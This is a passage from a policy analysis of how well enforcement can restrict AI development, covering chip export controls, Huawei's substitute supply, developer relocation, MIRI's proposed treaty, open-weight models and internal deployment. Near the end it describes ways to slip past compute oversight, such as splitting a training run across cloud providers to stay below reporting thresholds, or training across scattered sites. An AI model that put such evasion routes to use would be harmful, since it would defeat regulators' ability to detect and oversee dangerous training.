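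There is no well-documented case of a government punishing a cloud provider for renting computing power to a forbidden AI developer. The closest case involves Megaspeed. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes charges against an executive acting for the company, but they concern hardware allegedly sent to China, not computing power rented to a forbidden customer. Governments do have legal tools to punish providers, and have used sanctions against hosts such as Zservers that served ransomware groups.

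The United States has applied export controls to individual developers. In January 2025 it barred American companies from supplying Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, without a licence. Zhipu has kept releasing models, and says that it trained at least one of them on Huawei chips. Zhipu is only one example, and it has a friendly government and a domestic chip supplier. A developer with neither would probably have struggled more.

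### Huawei as the replacement supplier

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has taken part of the business that Nvidia lost. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial customer traffic. In a two-hour sample, it produced about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each request, more than fast enough for a commercial service.

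Running a finished model is easier than training one, which requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for months. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim along with DeepSeek's. Chinese hardware can therefore do both jobs, and the open question is how much of it exists.

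The best-documented Huawei data centre is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images, which illustrates why data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much heat and therefore how much electricity the buildings could handle, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Blurred fan blades showed which buildings were in use. They estimated that the site's capacity is equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

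Epoch AI has found that the record for the largest site doubles about every seven months, so a 14-fold gap amounts to a delay of only a little over two years. The record in August 2024 was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, the size Horinger reached in August 2026.

The delay is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The largest American site passed that level around the start of 2025, so Horinger would be about three years behind. The comparison covers only one Chinese site, and two others in China may be slightly larger.

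Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's will amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's 880,000 is still more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled up to the end of 2025.

Huawei's main obstacle to producing more AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Its leading chip of 2025 used processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of which it had stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China could make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

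When the United States controlled the chemicals used to refine cocaine, the effect lasted much longer once it controlled the substitute chemical as well. It has in effect taken the same approach to chips. Controls on chips alone would have encouraged Huawei to supply replacements, but controls on memory and on the machines that print circuits have limited how fast it can do so.

The American government also weakened the controls itself in early 2026, when it allowed limited sales to China of the H200, a chip considerably faster than anything Huawei makes. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* puts the cap at about 900,000, more than twice its forecast of 390,000 H200-equivalents for Huawei's production in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories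 could supply until 2028 or 2029. How many will arrive is uncertain, partly because the Chinese government has discouraged imports of American chips.

Developers in other countries could eventually buy from Huawei too, which would make cutting off supply less effective against anyone. Huawei postponed its international launch because Chinese customers wanted more chips than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). But in December, TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud business had begun to offer Ascend 950 computing overseas. A customer refused by every American provider might be able to buy computing from Huawei, at least while it has capacity to spare.

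### A rough net effect

If China would otherwise have bought 20% of the world's AI computing power, export controls had denied it about 2.4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, even after smuggling and replacement. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had usually accounted for 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. A 20% share of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents would have been about 4.4 million, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million, a third of them smuggled.

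On these numbers, the controls left China with less than half of what it would have had without them, and smuggling closed about a fifth of the gap that would otherwise have existed. This net effect is large compared with those of the booter seizures or the operations against botnets. The estimate may be too high, since Epoch AI also found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But Huawei's shortage suggests that supply currently limits them more than money does.

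### Why denial weakens with time

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. A ban that puts a model out of reach today may therefore no longer do so in three years, even if nobody smuggles chips.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared how much computing each combination needed to reach the same scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the requirement by a factor of 12 and better model design by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the methods of 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computing that those of 2019 did, a fall by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The rate may be different for the largest models, which use millions of times more computing than the ones tested.

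The length of the delay follows from three numbers:

years of delay = ln(1/s) / ln(r × g)

s is the share of the required computing power that the denied developer has, r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, and g is the factor by which the developer's own supply grows. For r, the table uses the measured value of 1.9 and, to illustrate faster progress, a value of 4.

| Requirement falls each year by | Developer's own supply | Delay with 7% of what is needed | Delay with 1% |
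|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Constant | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.9 times | Doubles each year | 2.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 times | Constant | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 times | Doubles each year | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |

Much stricter enforcement, which cuts the developer from 7% to 1%, adds three years in the first row but less than one in the last. Faster progress therefore reduces both the delay and the benefit of tightening the controls. These delays are for reaching a fixed level of capability. The denied developer can stay behind the leaders indefinitely, because they keep advancing while it catches up to their earlier level, so denial is better at preserving a lead than at preventing anyone from gaining a particular dangerous capability.

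Recent evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, since February 2026.

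That does not mean that the computing needed for a given model is falling seven times as fast, because a developer can also lower the loss by using more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. If that is right, the pace should slow again. OpenAI's data do not show how much computing each model used, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

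*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Improvements at that stage could make a model more dangerous without changing its loss, so a regulator who relied on loss to judge how long a ban would hold could be too optimistic.

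A developer denied chips benefits only from methods it knows. The methods that Patel and Han tested were public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret, so the computing power required probably falls more slowly for outsiders than for the leading companies. But secrecy only delays the spread of methods, because researchers change jobs and competitors can train on a leading model's answers, as Anthropic says three Chinese companies did with Claude.

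Violations also become harder to see as computing requirements fall. Horinger's operating buildings draw about 170 megawatts, and their cooling towers are visible from space. If the requirement falls by another factor of 44, the same training would need about 4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use. To find an illegal training run, an inspector would then have to know what a data centre's chips were doing. Once somebody published the finished model, others could use it without training it themselves.

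## Which findings carry over to AI developers and compute providers

The effects of enforcement have lasted longest where it took away something offenders could replace only slowly, such as LockBit affiliates' trust in the group or the supply of a controlled chemical. Frontier developers depend on many such things, but someone running a downloaded model on a home computer depends on almost none.

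### How the four targets compare

The table rates each kind of AI target on the five conditions that favour displacement and replacement. A high rating means the condition makes the forbidden activity likely to continue after enforcement, through the same people or others. The ratings are judgements based mostly on evidence from outside AI.

| Target | Cheap re-entry | Persistent demand | Portable skills and tools | Safe jurisdiction | Available substitutes |
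|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Small AI service | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Compute provider | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Anonymous operator of an open-weight model | High | High | High | High | High |

Replacing a frontier developer is slow and expensive. Huawei's best-documented data centre is more than two years behind the largest American one. Most customers just want a capable model, so many would accept a lawful one, as film pirates did after British courts blocked 53 sites. Customers who want a forbidden capability would keep looking. Researchers can move abroad more easily than chips can. Similarly, American manufacturers under strict air-quality rules expanded abroad but kept most of their business at home. Zhipu kept operating in a friendly country after the United States cut off its supplies,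 but it also had a domestic chip supplier. A developer that cannot release a model in one market can keep it in-house or release it in other markets, as Meta did when it withheld models from Europe.

Small AI services are much easier to revive. The booters that came back after the December 2022 seizures did so in a median of 19 hours. Visits to leading nudify sites rose during the lawsuits against them, but many other small services sell something that lawful firms also offer, so demand gets only a medium rating. Owners of small services can move their software to a new company but may lose access to the model behind it, just as sellers of counterfeit software kept their websites but lost their banks. Itai Tech ignored a lawsuit in California with little consequence, and customers of a closed nudify site had about 180 others to choose from.

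For compute providers, the main obstacle to starting again is the time it takes to build a data centre. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest of ten countries, and 42 months in Germany. Demand is strong enough that smuggled chips sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, but smugglers can't move data centres. A provider can find a safe jurisdiction, as the Russian host Aeza did for a while after American sanctions, but about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing was in the United States in 2025. A customer refused by one provider can try another, though a single government has authority over the five companies that own most of the capacity.

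An anonymous operator of an open-weight model rates high on every factor. Replacing a seized server takes hours, and anyone can copy the model file. The operator is often also the user, so there may be no buyers to deter. An operator whom investigators cannot identify is safe in any country. Substitutes are also abundant, since Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

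The cost of re-entry deserves the most weight. In the worked example of drug sellers, it determined how many newcomers replaced arrested sellers, even though demand stayed the same. Because re-entry is expensive for frontier developers and compute providers, they are better targets for enforcement than their medium ratings in the other columns suggest.

### The argument that enforcement only moves AI development

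In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued against a moratorium on training more capable models. Belrose thought a worldwide moratorium unlikely and considered one adopted by only a few Western countries. Developers there could train illegally on hardware rented abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign companies, perhaps by working remotely. Governments outside the moratorium would try to attract AI investment to get ahead. Belrose expected research to go "underground, and to countries with looser regulations and safety requirements", which criminologists would call malign displacement.

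The export controls provide some support for this forecast, although the Chinese companies that rent chips abroad are using a gap in the rules more than evading enforcement.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument about replacement in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Anthropic would lose a great deal from a halt, but Amodei supports rules that would bind it.

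American officials have extended the argument to much milder rules. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) quotes Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump on AI, as worrying that the country could lose its lead because of 1,200 different state laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In these remarks, neither official distinguishes between rules by how much they slow a developer down. A duty to report accidents takes some staff time, whereas a ban on large training runs ends the business, so only the ban gives a company much reason to leave.

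The best evidence that AI activity moves comes from data centres. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, while construction in the region continued. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. These investments show that companies could build elsewhere, but not how much Singapore's pause contributed, because demand in those countries was growing anyway. Projects also move short distances. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. Contrary to Purser, the institute concludes that a moratorium should cover the whole country.

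In the Carnegie study's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, and drops the United States from second to fifth of the ten countries. Doubling the price of electricity costs less. A licensing system that held up construction for a year could therefore send new projects abroad, but a duty to check customers' identities probably would not. Existing data centres would stay where they are either way. The Emirates also look less attractive than the model's main estimate implies, because it leaves out the war with Iran, whose military has threatened AI data centres there.

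### The argument that the rules can hold

*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains that companies selling new digital tokens might have moved to Europe after American regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017, because they could run a sale from almost anywhere. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that leaving would be hard for a frontier developer, because it would have to take its chips, staff, money and models with it.

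The essay argues that the president can stop all of these except the staff without asking Congress. Export rules already cover advanced chips, and moving them abroad counts as an export even if the company does not sell them. An emergency-powers law would let the president freeze foreign transactions, including transfers of money and probably of models. A move involving hundreds of employees could not stay secret, and banks and cloud companies that helped would risk prosecution. A developer that moved abroad anyway would still need new chips from manufacturers that depend on American technology.

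Readers objected that the same government has allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China. The essay replies that such sales still benefit American companies, whereas a developer's departure would not. That is plausible, but it means the barrier depends on what a president wants, so it would be most dependable against a developer fleeing a rule the president supported. A smaller country has no comparable power over its developers, because it controls neither the chips nor the banks.

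Companies have also threatened to leave and then stayed. Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might leave the EU if its rules went too far. OpenAI still sells in the EU.

The boldest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the chips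 and monitoring their use.

Scher and colleagues accept much of Belrose's reasoning about partial bans. They estimate that if the United States alone halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted, without enforcement elsewhere, the delay would be perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose a halt that covers everyone.

In a later essay, MIRI's governance team concedes that researchers may move to countries outside the treaty, and that one reckless project would be enough to defeat it. It proposes several remedies:

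- Members would deny outsiders chips, chipmaking machines and access to cloud computing.
- They would make it a crime for their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world.
- Former AI researchers would receive paid work on safer projects, which would make them more expensive to recruit.
- A project that continued regardless would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

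The duty not to assist resembles the warnings to gang members in Boston, since it applies to people wherever they go. But it deters them only as far as they fear arrest, and a researcher who settles permanently in a hostile country may never be arrested. The evidence for chip controls is stronger, because a shortage of memory has held back even Huawei. MIRI's comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring, because MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a country that breaks the rules, even though North Korea built nuclear weapons.

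Amodei's position falls between the two camps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers, including help with biological weapons, and that the government be able to block their release. He also proposed that democracies share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Like MIRI, he relies on controlling the supply of chips, but he expects this to slow authoritarian countries for only a few years. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, whereas MIRI's plan needs China as a founding member.

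This disagreement about China is decisive for a halt, but it matters much less for rules on testing and release, which can reduce the danger from a country's own developers even if other countries refuse to join. Abiri also denies that loosening such rules would secure a lead, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But if capabilities spread that fast, a strict rule in one country also delays a dangerous capability by only a few months.

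### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's parameters is irreversible in a way that few crimes are. The FBI could delete the Qakbot malware from infected computers after taking over the botnet, but no authority can delete a model from the private disks of everyone who has downloaded it. Hugging Face could remove its copy, and casual users might then give up, but anyone who already had the file could share it again. Users also adapt published models and publish the results, so a regulator would have to find those versions as well.

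Enforcement therefore has to come before a company publishes a model, while the target is still a known company with staff, chips and investors. Fining the company afterwards may deter its next release but does nothing about the model already published. One company can supply models to thousands of anonymous operators, so stopping one release could achieve more than many later seizures.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that severe restrictions on open models could push users towards informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, because most countries and organisations cannot train or host the most capable models. This is a forecast, but it fits what happened when Italy banned ChatGPT and many users looked for ways round the block. The risk is greatest for ordinary models that people want for lawful purposes. It is a weaker objection to withholding the few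 models that give unusual help with weapons or cyberattacks, provided that safer ones stay available.

Users of large models also depend on hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 13 of them, or seven if the user compresses it to half the size. Few people own that many, and a compute provider can refuse to rent them. This barrier weakens as hardware improves and developers fit more capability into smaller models. It doesn't apply to many of the image models used to make sexual deepfakes, which can run on a home computer.

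### A developer with no customers to frighten

Several of the more successful operations worked by driving customers or partners away. The revived booters never won back most of their visitors, and LockBit never regained its affiliates' trust. A developer that uses its best model only in-house has no outside users to drive away.

A developer can use its strongest model for AI research and sell only weaker ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this internal use matters even if everything the company sells is safe, because it determines what the company builds next. The paper adds that companies can describe much internal use as research, which laws often exempt. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), domestic AI rules bind foreign providers only if they operate in the country or sell to it.

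Such a developer still needs money. If it spent $10 billion a year and had $15 billion in the bank, it could continue for 18 months after regulators banned all its sales, and would then need new investors. Some investors would avoid a company in open conflict with its government, but others might pay more, because a model that speeds up research could be worth more than the lost sales. Cutting off computing power would therefore stop internal work faster than a ban on sales, because it works regardless of who uses the model.

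Staff can also put pressure on a company in place of customers. American employers who feared an OSHA press release seem to have feared their own workers' reaction most. Workers are also best placed to notice forbidden work inside a company. Purser proposes legal protection for employees of AI companies who report dangers, which would raise the chance of detection. That chance matters more for deterrence than the size of the penalty.

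Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a programming tool that improves a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything in particular. Companies could then displace their work without relocating, by switching to methods the wording left out.

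### When one survivor is enough

An operation that removes 80% of an illegal trade is a success if harm rises with volume. If nudify sites produce images of 1,000 people a week and enforcement cuts that to 200, then 800 fewer people a week are harmed, even though some sites survive.

Other dangers arise if even one developer succeeds. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". A model that could guide a small group through making a biological weapon raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

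If enforcement stops eight of ten projects trying to build a forbidden system, how much the remaining two matter depends on how likely each is to succeed.

| Chance that each project succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Chance that at least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75% |

If each project is unlikely to succeed, stopping eight of them removes about three-quarters of the danger, almost as much as it would for a harm that depends on volume. If each has an even chance, stopping eight removes only a quarter. The claim that one surviving project decides the outcome is therefore true of a system that several groups could build but much less true of one that is still barely within reach, so enforcement is more valuable early.

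The table assumes that the projects are independent and enforcement stops them at random, but the survivors are likely to be the most determined. The booter seizures of December 2022 seem to have driven out the least committed operators, and MIRI worries that a partial halt would slow the careful developers and leave the reckless ones ahead. The remaining projects might also hire the researchers and rent the chips that the others had to give up. If that raised each project's chance of success from 5% to 15%, the chance that at least one of the two succeeded would rise from 10% to 28%.

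### Breaking up large developers

Police operations and internal disputes have helped to split large ransomware groups into smaller ones, but the number of victims has not fallen. An affiliate needs only a few tools and a partner to attack a company, so breaking up a big group does little to reduce attacks.

Frontier training is different because it benefits from scale. Suppose a regulator split a leading developer into ten companies, each with a tenth of its computing power. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 1.9 a year and each company's supply stays constant, then by the formula for chip denial, each would need about 3.6 years to reach the model that the original company could have trained immediately. If the requirement falls by a factor of four a year, the delay is about 1.7 years. Running a finished model does not need the same concentration of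 computing power, and ten small companies can serve its users almost as well as one large one.

A rule's threshold determines which of these situations it applies to. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses half of that, 1,000 H100s reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about 23 days. The largest site in the world, with more than a million H100-equivalents, could in principle reach it in about half an hour. A limit that low would cover many organisations besides the frontier developers, and the case for enforcing rules on a handful of firms does not extend to all of them.

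Developers may also learn to train large models on scattered machines. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that this would make training harder to detect and shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, using methods that need little communication between sites. Those models are about a hundredth the size of Meituan's trillion-parameter model, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier models.

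A developer could also split one run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Hiding a run of 10^24 operations from a threshold of 10^22 would take at least 100 parts, each using about ten H100s for 23 days. Each part would look like an ordinary customer's job. Providers could catch this only by comparing records, which no current American rule requires.

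Training spread across many sites still needs advanced chips, and Kryś and colleagues note that export controls remain relevant. Mueller, the strongest sceptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, therefore goes too far for now in claiming that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computers. But according to the paper, frontier training could become less visible within a decade if methods for spreading it out continue to improve.

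### What a delay is worth

When harm rises with the volume of an activity, a short interruption has value even if the activity recovers completely. Booter attacks recovered in early 2023, but the seizures had still prevented some attacks before then. Likewise, a regulator that keeps a fraud service offline for six weeks spares six weeks' worth of victims, and can weigh that benefit against the operation's cost.

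A delay also punishes companies with expensive equipment. The Carnegie study estimates that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so suspending it for a month would hurt its owner far more than most fines, even if every customer found another provider the same day.

Delaying a single dangerous system is useful only if someone uses the time. Purser asks supporters of a moratorium what they plan to do with the extra time. Amodei wants the democracies to use a lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. Scher and colleagues hope for a halt long enough to work out how to keep a superintelligence under control, which might take decades. By that standard, the six months they expect from an American halt would be nearly worthless on their own, but they could be enough to negotiate a wider agreement or finish testing a particular model.

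Belrose doubts that researchers would use a halt well, because they learn how to control powerful models by working with them. Another worry is that hardware would keep improving during a halt, so AI would leap forward when it ended. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, which is a 16-fold increase over ten years but only about 15% over six months. The largest data centres, however, have been doubling in size every seven months, so a developer that kept building during a six-month halt could resume with a site about 80% larger. If a halt covered training but not construction, it would therefore only delay some of the progress it was meant to prevent.

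For an open-weight model, the useful delay comes before publication. If the model is good at finding software flaws, a few months' notice lets defenders use it first and fix what it finds. The same few months would achieve less against a model that helps make biological weapons. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.
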